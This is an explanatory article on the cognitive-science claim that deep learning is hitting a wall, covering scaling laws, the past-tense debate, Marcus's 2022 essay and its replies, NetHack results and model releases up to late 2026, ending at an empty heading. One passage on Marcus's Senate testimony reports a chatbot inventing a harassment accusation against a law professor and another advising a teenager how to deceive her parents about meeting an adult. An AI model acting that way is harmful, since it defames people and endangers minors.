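# The claim by cognitive scientists that deep learning is hitting a wall

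## What do the critics mean by a wall, and who are they?

Critics who say deep learning is hitting a wall argue that larger neural networks, trained on more data, will not by themselves become machines that reason reliably. The best-known of these critics is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gave the claim its slogan. The underlying dispute goes back to the 1980s, when psychologists argued over whether a small network could learn the past tense of English verbs. Critics from computer science and robotics have since joined in, and the word "wall" now covers at least three different claims.

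### Networks, prediction and the scaling laws

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, compare its output with the right answer, and change every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks of many layers. The extra layers make it harder to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, so an algorithm called back-propagation calculates each contribution by passing the error backwards from the output.

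A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. Companies then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as a correct answer.

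The standard measure of a model's error is its cross-entropy loss. For each token this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, 2.30 if it gave it one in ten. The loss is the average over a long stretch of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how it changes as models grow. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a power law in parameters, in data and in computation, so long as the other two were not in short supply. For the number of parameters N the law is

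L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where Nc is a constant that depends on how one cuts the text into tokens. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation spent in the best way. The shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly mattered.

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. By the same arithmetic, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

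The curves became the main evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the view that scaling (adding parameters, data and computation without changing the basic method) is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues did not go that far. They pointed out that a power law means diminishing returns and the loss must eventually level off, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Their own formulas for data and computation contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, within a factor of ten, so at least one of them had to fail by then. It is also unclear why the loss should follow a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the question as open.

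More important for this dispute, the loss does not measure reasoning. A model can lower it by getting better at spelling, or at guessing which surname follows which first name. Marcus objects in the Nautilus essay that predicting words is different from comprehension. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that it still needed to be checked whether a lower loss brings better performance on language tasks, and that a smooth curve might hide sudden gains in ability. So the curve settles little on its own. An optimist can correctly point out that it showed no bend across more than six orders of magnitude, and a pessimist can correctly point to the resources each further step requires.

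### Symbols, and the argument over "goed"

Marcus and his allies think deep learning lacks symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit variables, rules and structures that apply to any value. Algebra and ordinary software work this way. In Marcus's example, the rule x = y + 2 uses two variables (x and y) and an operation (addition). Binding y to 12, which means giving it that value for one calculation, makes x 14. The rule works the same way for numbers nobody has seen before, so binding y to 7,000,001 makes x 7,000,003. A network that learns from pairs of numbers has only its weights, and researchers have to test whether those weights implement the rule or only approximate it near the training examples. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbol manipulation, though researchers dispute how much of the symbolic part people must build by hand.

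English verbs were the first big test case. Many children say "went", later start saying "goed", and then return to "went". The usual explanation was that the child has discovered a rule, add *-ed*, and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network that contained no such rule. One set of units encoded the sound of the verb's stem and another the sound of its past tense, and a connection with an adjustable weight ran from every unit in the first set to every unit in the second. If an output unit stayed off when it should have come on, the training procedure slightly raised the weights from the active input units and lowered the output unit's threshold. If the unit came on wrongly, the procedure did the reverse. After training, the same weights handled both "walked" and "went", and the network had passed through something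 like the children's stages. Rumelhart and McClelland compared this to a honeycomb, whose hexagons can be described by a rule even though the wax contains no statement of it.

In *On Language and Connectionism* ("connectionism" was the name for the neural-network approach to the mind), Pinker and Prince (1988) listed eight faults in the model. Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) revisited the debate in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* and summarized the most damaging ones. The network represented each word as an unordered set of three-sound fragments, so it could not distinguish some words, such as *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand. By Pinker and Prince's estimate, it ranked the correct past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs. It often made regular verbs irregular, turning "ping" into "pang", which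 children rarely do. Even the childlike stages in its learning owed a good deal to the order of the training data, because Rumelhart and McClelland had trained it first on mostly irregular verbs and then added a large number of regular ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made a more general attack in the same volume of the journal *Cognition*. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they observed that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. If thoughts have structured parts, as a sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, then these two thoughts consist of the same parts, and anyone who can think one can think the other. But if each thought is a single unstructured pattern, someone could have one without the other, much as a tourist can memorise one line of a phrase book and not the next. Because minds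 do not have such gaps, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that minds work on structured symbols.

They allowed that a network could implement a symbolic system, as a silicon chip does. The network would then be only the hardware, and the explanation would still be in terms of symbols. This concession makes the argument hard to refute with results, because if a network does come to reason systematically, the argument's defenders can say that it has learned to manipulate symbols. The argument also has a gap, since it shows that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity but leaves open whether training could produce it.

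Marcus came into the dispute as a doctoral student at MIT. For his thesis, *On rules and exceptions*, and a monograph with Steven Pinker and four others, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), he analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. Errors like "goed" were rare, with a median rate of 2.5%. They did not become more common as regular verbs took up a larger share of the child's vocabulary, as the network account had predicted they would. Nor did children make more errors on a verb such as "feel" because it sounds like regular verbs such as "heal" and "peel". Marcus and his co-authors preferred the explanation that a child looks up the irregular form in memory and adds *-ed* by rule when memory fails. *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996) added evidence from German, where fewer than 10% of nouns take the plural *-s* but speakers still use it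 as the default for names and borrowed words. The psychologist Michael Maratsos challenged the low error rate in *More overregularizations after all* (2000), reporting substantial periods of overregularisation in three children.

Kirov and Cotterell largely answered the question of whether a network could learn the English past tense. They took 4,039 English verbs, held some back, and trained a network of the type then used for machine translation. It got about 99% of the unseen regular verbs right but only 29% of the unseen irregulars, and every error was the kind children make, such as "throwed" for "threw". A rule-learning program given the same data got 100% of the regulars and none of the irregulars. They concluded that modern networks escape most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Their network used a different design that read the sounds in order, rather than a larger version of the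 1986 model. The result is therefore strong evidence against the view that networks could not learn the past tense, but much weaker evidence on whether scaling is enough.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked Pinker and Prince at the time whether they thought that. "There may be some nets that can learn it", they wrote in an answer that appeared in AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list for AI researchers. Their claim was about how children learn and about one kind of network. Harnad replied that he had reread the paper and still found it ambiguous.

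### Three claims under one word

One meaning of "wall" is the *insufficiency claim*, that scaling alone will not reach general intelligence. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to get there, and Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need". The claim has no date attached and is compatible with years of rapid improvement. A generally intelligent system built by scaling alone would refute it, but the two sides would first have to agree on what "alone" permits. They could disagree, for example, about whether it permits a language model to write and run computer code.

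The *slowdown claim* is that progress is about to slow. Marcus also makes this claim in his 2018 paper, where he writes that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He opens the paper with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, that the field had already reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. The Nautilus essay repeated the suggestion for language models. A slowdown claim is a forecast, so events can settle it within a few years. The power laws do not imply a slowdown, since companies can increase their spending faster than the returns per dollar fall. The slowdown claim is also independent of the insufficiency claim. A method may improve quickly for a decade and still stop short of general intelligence, or it may stall for lack of money or electricity even if nothing is wrong with the method itself.

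The *impossibility claim* is that neural networks can never do some particular thing, so a single counterexample refutes it. The best-known precedent dates from 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks have severe limits and went on to doubt that more complex ones would do much better. Their proof still stands, but Marcus himself judged their doubt unduly pessimistic. Marcus's 2001 argument about rules is partly an impossibility claim, but it concerned particular kinds of network with particular training. Belle and Marcus come close to making an impossibility claim, but hedge it, when they call the limitations of purely neural models "perhaps fundamentally irreparable".

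### The critics

Eight critics come up often, and only two of them, Marcus and Iris van Rooij, are cognitive scientists. Marcus, now an emeritus professor at New York University, has made both the insufficiency and the slowdown claims, and wants hybrid systems. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university and Marcus's frequent co-author, studies common-sense reasoning and is known for finding everyday situations that models get wrong. Van Rooij, who works at Radboud University in the Netherlands, goes furthest, arguing from the mathematics of computation that no feasible amount of learning from data can produce human-like cognition.

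Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is a computer scientist whose work on analogy and abstraction is close to cognitive science. She mostly questions the evidence, because a high score on a test may not reflect the ability the test is named for. Chollet, a software engineer who wrote the Keras programming library, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and built the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot reliably plan or check their own plans, but he is happy to use them to generate ideas that a separate program verifies.

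Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Turing Award partly for his work on causal reasoning. His objection is about data more than networks. A learner generally cannot work out from observations alone, however many it has, what would happen if someone intervened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company iRobot, mainly disputes forecasts, and expects new technology to spread far more slowly than its promoters say. Brooks is not a defender of symbolic AI either, and made his name around 1990 by attacking it.

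## What did the 2022 essay argue, and how was it answered?

The Nautilus essay appeared on 10 March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT, when the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. Much of its argument had already appeared in Marcus's 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten concerns. Marcus argued that deep learning needs too much data and that what it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to new tasks. He wrote that it has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence, and struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states. He also considered it opaque, and said that it makes little use of existing knowledge, such as Newton's laws, and cannot by itself tell causation from correlation. His remaining concerns were that it presumes a stable world, gives approximate answers that can't be fully trusted, and is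 hard for engineers to build on. Marcus saw many of these problems as extensions of one weakness, which is that networks do badly on cases unlike their training examples. The 2022 essay applied the list to large language models and added an argument about scaling.

### The argument step by step

The essay opens with a failed forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Marcus thinks deep learning is good at recognising patterns and works best where rough results are good enough. His iPhone found an old, unlabelled photo of a rabbit because it resembled other rabbit photos. The same kind of software occasionally confuses baby pictures of his two children, which hardly matters, but a single error in radiology or a driverless car can kill someone.

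He adds that the errors are worst on outliers, meaning cases that differ substantially from the training data. One network labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough.

Marcus's main example from language comes from tests that he and Davis ran on GPT-3. They gave it a short story in which you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and cannot smell it, and you are very thirsty, "So you …". GPT-3 continued: "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus concluded that GPT-3 could not reason about the most basic everyday events. A single completion is weak evidence for that. GPT-3 was trained to produce likely continuations, and a story that mentions how a drink looks and smells resembles a story about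 poison, so the ending may reflect the conventions of fiction more than ignorance about juice. Marcus's complaint about reliability still applies, because anyone who wanted to know whether the drink was safe would have got a wrong answer.

He then turns to the scaling laws. Besides his objection about comprehension, he points out that they are observations and could stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably began to do after several decades. He also thinks scaling has already begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and cites DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, as evidence. He cites Google's paper on LaMDA, a model built for conversation, for the conclusion that bigger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy.

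This evidence supports the complaint about measurement better than it supports the claim of a slowdown. A model that gets better at predicting web text also gets better at predicting the insults and myths in it, so there was little reason to expect better prediction to reduce toxicity or improve truthfulness. Weak gains in reasoning and common sense would be more worrying, but Marcus gives no figures showing how weak they were.

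His remedy is hybrid AI, and he gives four reasons for it:

1. Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and learning all of it again from scratch is a foolhardy burden.
2. Deep learning on its own struggles even with arithmetic.
3. Symbols are still better for many kinds of computation, including complex reasoning, exact arithmetic, relations between parts and wholes, database queries and formal verification (proving that a design meets its specification).
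4. Neural networks are black boxes, and a hybrid could connect their learning to explicit symbols that people can read.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because recipes and histories are text, which language models train on. The second and third were fair descriptions of the systems of 2022. The fourth would be a reason to want hybrids even if pure networks reasoned perfectly. Marcus also had working examples of hybrids. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s that explores possible moves and replies, and he also counts the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 as a hybrid.

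### The NetHack contest

The essay's most striking evidence comes from NetHack, a 1987 video game in which the player descends through around 50 levels of a dungeon to retrieve an amulet and carry it out. Every game has a new dungeon, and players cannot reload after their character dies. Marcus reports that at a 2021 competition, a purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entries "by a score of 3 to 1". He suspects this happened because players cannot memorise a dungeon that keeps changing, so they have to reason about the things in it and how they relate.

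*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) confirms the ratio, which compares median in-game scores. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the symbolic lead at more than four to one, so Marcus did not exaggerate it. But no program won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, according to the organisers' NetHack Challenge report. The best program, AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, which Hambro and colleagues consider only just above a beginner's score.

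The best "neural" entry, RAPH, was a hybrid. Hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network handled only the fighting. The symbolic programs finished first, the hybrid next, and the more purely neural entries behind it. This ranking is awkward for both sides, because adding symbols to a network seems to have helped, as Marcus would expect, but the kind of system he recommends lost badly to purely symbolic programs.

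The organisers also explain the result differently. People who wrote symbolic programs could put in what they knew about the game. AutoAscend, for example, ate fresh corpses before packed rations, and prayed when it was fainting from hunger unless it had prayed in the last 500 turns. The networks had to discover such strategies by trial and error from rare rewards, and nobody knew a good way to give them the advice on the NetHack wiki. The networks also had trouble keeping information in memory. So the contest partly compared human expertise with learning from scratch. It was also a poor test of scaling, because one of the two starter networks that teams could build on trained in under 24 hours on a single graphics card. In Marcus's favour, both winning symbolic teams had meant to enter the neural track, but switched because their symbolic methods scaled better.

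Language models at first played NetHack very badly. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best model tested was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, which averaged 1.57% on a scale where 100% means winning the game. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the best reinforcement learning agents, which were trained on the game itself, were still improving after 30 billion training samples.

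Results for newer language models vary widely. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, let models play ten games at a time and then revise their own notes and tools, with the networks' weights fixed. Over 40 rounds Claude Opus 5.5 went from a mean score of about 2,000 to about 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol slipped from about 570 to 420. (The rules differed from those of 2021, so the scores are not comparable with AutoAscend's.)

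On 21 September 2026 a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed NetHack after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Kenny, the programmer who set it the task, believes this is the first recorded victory by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also wrote the whole harness, the software through which it saw and played the game. Its character was a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes all the wins by programs up to then as narrow, because they needed lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Ryan, Khan and Wilson's own tool finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of starting conditions, but it searches through possible courses of play, which is easier than surviving a single game with no second chance.

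Systems based on neural networks can therefore now handle NetHack, though not reliably. Whether a model that writes its own software still counts as deep learning alone is a separate dispute.

### Which wall the essay describes

Most of the essay supports the claim that deep learning is insufficient on its own. Marcus writes that deep learning will turn out to be "only a tiny part of what we need to build" to get trustworthy AI, and his four reasons for hybrid systems also support the claim.

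The slowdown claim rests on the title and one short passage, in which Marcus writes that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". The title omits both qualifiers and puts the collision in the present tense. Marcus later told Leah Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in this essay, but it was already in a 2017 remark by Chollet that Marcus himself had quoted.

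Marcus never claims that any task is impossible for deep learning, so a single success, in NetHack or anywhere else, cannot refute his essay. His harshest criticisms are of one model, GPT-3. He writes only that deep learning in general "frequently" stumbles on novelty, and he even remarks that embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, look a lot like symbols.

### Ridicule, and a serious reply

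Many of the first replies were jokes about the title. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mocked Marcus in April 2022, as Marcus recalls in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*. Altman's colleague Greg Brockman posted a picture on the theme made with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, which garbled the words of the title. Altman's best-known phrase, "mediocre deep learning skeptic", comes from Marcus's account in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*. The remark contains no argument, but the systems announced within about two months of the essay suggested to outsiders that deep learning was still advancing. They included DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm.

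Marcus later responded to Altman. In November 2023, he said a talk Altman had just given in Cambridge showed that Altman now shared his view that the field needed new ideas. He made the same point again after the release of GPT-5. If Altman did change his mind, he accepted the claim that deep learning is insufficient, not the claim that its progress is slowing.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a much better reply in the magazine *Noema*. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* first reviews the problems neural networks have faced. In the 1960s they could not compute non-linear functions, a problem back-propagation later solved. Then they were hard to train, then they lacked data and computing power, and then they needed too many examples labelled by hand, until models such as GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text. Critics saw each problem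 as a wall, but researchers overcame it. Browning and LeCun expect the same to happen with symbolic reasoning.

Browning and LeCun agree with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but they deny that engineers have to build the ability in. In their view, symbols are largely cultural inventions that people acquire through general learning, as when children learn to do long multiplication column by column. A network could likewise learn to use symbols from examples. They also have a technical objection to adding a hand-written module for manipulating symbols. Training requires that a slight change in a weight produce a slight change in the output. A module that returns one discrete answer or another provides no gradient for training to use, so the error cannot pass back through it. They think forcing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck and prevent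 the unexpected solutions that make deep learning useful.

Browning and LeCun acknowledge that the systems of 2022 were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes produced a pink beagle, or a squirrel in the harness. If symbolic skill comes in degrees, this is a partial success that more training can improve. Someone who thinks the skill is all or nothing, as they say Marcus does, would conclude that the system has no grasp of the sentence's structure. Browning and LeCun also concede that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up", which grants Marcus the narrow form of the insufficiency claim.

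In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus emphasized the concessions. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had called in *Nature* in 2015 for replacing the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors, but LeCun was now calling symbol manipulation necessary. Marcus also denied holding the views that Browning and LeCun had attributed to him, saying that he had never claimed progress would stop altogether and that his 2001 book had left open whether symbol manipulation is innate. The text of the Nautilus essay supports him on the first point, though its title made the misreading easy.

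He replied to the argument from history that past success is weak evidence about the future, and that there was a specific reason for doubt in this case. Networks fail when test cases differ in kind from the training data, and he thought they had made little progress on that in twenty years. Google's Minerva, then new, scored 50% on a hard high-school mathematics exam but still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He also defended building structure into AI systems. Infants generalise abstract patterns long before anyone teaches them arithmetic. LeCun's own best-known invention, the convolutional network, is wired to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in an image, which makes it learn more efficiently.

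Marcus's main conceptual point was that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it acquired them. This is fair as a definition, but it leaves his practical advice open to challenge. If a network trained in the ordinary way came to manipulate symbols reliably, Marcus could count it as a hybrid, yet nobody would have had to add the symbolic machinery that the Nautilus essay recommended.

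Marcus sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it given the right data and training, and those that cannot learn it fully even then. He wrote that the deep learning systems of 2022 appeared to belong in the last group. Browning and LeCun thought such systems were already doing some symbolic reasoning and would get better at it. Scientific American has since reported LeCun as saying that hybrid, or neurosymbolic, approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

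## How did the argument reach Congress and the press, and how did each new model change its reception?

Marcus started a newsletter on Substack in May 2022, two months after the Nautilus essay. DeepMind had just announced its Gato model, and Nando de Freitas, a researcher there, had declared "The Game is Over!", meaning that researchers now only had to make such models bigger and more efficient. The newsletter, now titled *Marcus on AI*, let him respond to a new model within hours. He testified in Congress a year after starting it.

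### GPT-4 and the Senate hearing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a year and four days after the essay. The company reported that the model scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in about the bottom 10%. If the essay's title was read as a forecast, it had failed its first test. Marcus replied in the newsletter that GPT-4 was impressive but still made things up, as he had predicted in December 2022. OpenAI also warned users in its own report about hallucinations, the plausible false statements that a language model presents as fact.

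GPT-4 was a less clear test of the insufficiency claim, because outsiders could not tell how much of its improvement came from scale. OpenAI kept the model's size, training data and training computation secret, and had also trained it on people's ratings of its answers.

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Sam Altman (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman had mocked Marcus in public thirteen months earlier. In his written statement Marcus compared the new systems to bulls in a china shop. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Another had advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Marcus asked that independent scientists get access to new systems before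 their wide release, as part of a safety evaluation resembling a clinical trial. He thought the world might eventually need a neutral international body for AI safety, similar to the physics laboratory CERN.

He went further at the hearing. Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* reported that he supported Altman's idea of a government agency for AI, which he had not asked for in writing. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) presented him as the expert who warned that the nation's fate might depend on tough rules.

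The case for oversight needs only that the systems are unreliable today and that millions of people use them. It would hold even if deep learning were not hitting a wall and the next models improved quickly. This may be why senators were more receptive to Marcus than AI researchers, who were arguing with him about scaling.

### The reports of late 2024

The mockery went on for another year. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was still promoting scale in his talks, and in June Elon Musk circulated a meme making fun of the idea that deep learning would hit a wall.

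In November, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains from bigger models. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) recounts in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* that a wave of articles then declared that AI had hit a wall. The investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the company's Ignite conference that the scaling laws were "not physical laws" and compared them to Moore's law, as Marcus had done in 2022.

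In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) collected these remarks for the readers of *Fortune* and concluded that "pure scaling has not worked", meaning that it had not produced artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite investments of around half a trillion dollars. He added several recent "cracks in the scaling edifice". The payments company Klarna had backed away from its all-in bet on AI. The start-up Humane had cancelled its wearable AI pin, though a product's failure is weak evidence about whether larger networks reason better. More relevantly, the mathematician Daniel Litt had found massive hallucinations in OpenAI's research tool, Deep Research.

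Marcus's best example was Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, because it used 15 times the computation of Grok 2. It gave Marcus a confident report of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. But the scaling laws predict roughly this kind of modest improvement, since 15 times the computation lowers the loss by only about 13%. Grok 3 is therefore stronger evidence against Musk's promise of "the smartest AI on the earth" than against the scaling laws.

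"Pure scaling" also covered less than "deep learning", the term in the 2022 title. The difference had begun to matter because OpenAI's o1 had introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These models are still neural networks, but the companies had changed how they trained them as well as how much computation they used. Marcus accepted that extra time to reason would help "at least on some kinds of problems". He noted that every company was demonstrating it on mathematics and code, where companies can generate huge amounts of verified data, and doubted that it would work well in the open-ended real world. He also told readers to expect a major market correction, "possibly soon".

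### GPT-5 and the three months after it

GPT-5, which Lovely calls the most hyped AI release of all time, came out on 7 August 2025 and disappointed people. *New Scientist* wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown in AI progress. The *New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. These publications were taking seriously a view that the heads of the leading companies had laughed at in 2022. In September, Marcus argued in the *New York Times* that the dream of imminent superintelligence was breaking.

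The journalists were judging GPT-5 against its publicity, and a single launch is weak evidence of a trend. Three months later, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 changed how programmers worked. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes both models as incremental improvements that were enough to take coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs software itself) from "often make mistakes" to "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis".

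The improvement was in reliability, which bears directly on Marcus's main complaint. But it came in code, one of the two fields where he had said the new methods would work best. Willison also asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he judged both models' attempts "pretty terrible".

### GPT-6 Astra and a change of tone

Marcus's posts on the newest models are more positive. When the first results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September 2026, Marcus (2026) called it "pretty impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance".

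Marcus's warmth came partly from vindication, because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often against what he describes as exceptional hostility, and now an OpenAI product was building them. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles reported that Astra had written a compact symbolic model of each puzzle, recording the state of the level and the effect of each control. Marcus still called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. He complained that OpenAI had explained little about how the system worked and had given an early look to enthusiasts but not to sceptics. He called his whole judgement very tentative.

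Meanwhile, broadcasters were interviewing Gary Marcus about the dangers of AI. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) aired on the day technology executives met President Trump amid worries about AI models losing control. A week later, Moriarty (2026) reported Marcus's warning for Fox Business in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the politics site Talking Points Memo recommended him to its readers as a highly respected critic.

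In his 2023 testimony, Marcus called these systems both inept and dangerous, and the two charges were compatible because much of the danger came from the ineptitude. By the autumn of 2026 they were harder to reconcile, because some of the harms he described came from tools that worked well. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists among the harms a deluge of computer break-ins that some people called "Black October".

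### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the total at 372 open problems, 63% of them solved in full and another 27% in special cases. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use, "with no generality whatsoever", of artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. He wrote that he could not tell which because OpenAI had not described the procedure, the architecture or the failure rate.

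He had a point about secrecy, since only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them. Leech and colleagues do give a rough failure rate. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. They also found that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. The model could evidently solve problems without a finished machine check, though Lean may still have been used in its training.

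In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argued that competition had driven prices down and left the AI companies without profits, as Marcus had warned in 2023. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He also accepted that it could be argued reliability was improving, but thought it might not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. Three days later, *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) declared that the bubble looked to have finally popped. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and the company had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, under whom it had financed many of its own customers.

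The correction came 21 months after he said in *Fortune* that it might be imminent. It was also partly about Huang, whom Trump intervened to reinstate before the end of the month, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. Falling share prices are in any case weak evidence about the technology, because investors can overpay for something that is improving fast.

Four days after Marcus declared the bubble over, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The proof filled 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), who mocks a dismissive nickname for language models in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The communities that maintain Lean and its library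 verified the proof, and forecasters had not expected one until 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against generalising from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus believed that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. The work also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new technique. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and did not carry over to much else.

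The complaint about length was soon out of date. Within the week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, Mowshowitz reports, or about 1,100 pages at the same density. The comparison to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, fits Lean and mathlib because they are useful only for formal work. It fits Claude poorly because Claude models also write software that programmers use every day. The argument from verifiability remains, and Marcus can fairly say that he made it in advance, in 2024.

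Other critics based their objection on what mathematics is for. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs have not done so. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine can settle the question, which critics of deep learning would hardly have accepted in 2022.

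Some researchers had lost patience with the sceptics before the Riemann proof. In September, Aaronson (2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics insist that nobody ever doubted the latest achievement and then demand another one. This only partly describes Marcus, who called the Riemann result amazing and did not pretend to have expected it. But his overall view has hardly changed. In Dubai in early December, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep comprehension, according to the Turkish report *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026).

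### Three announced walls

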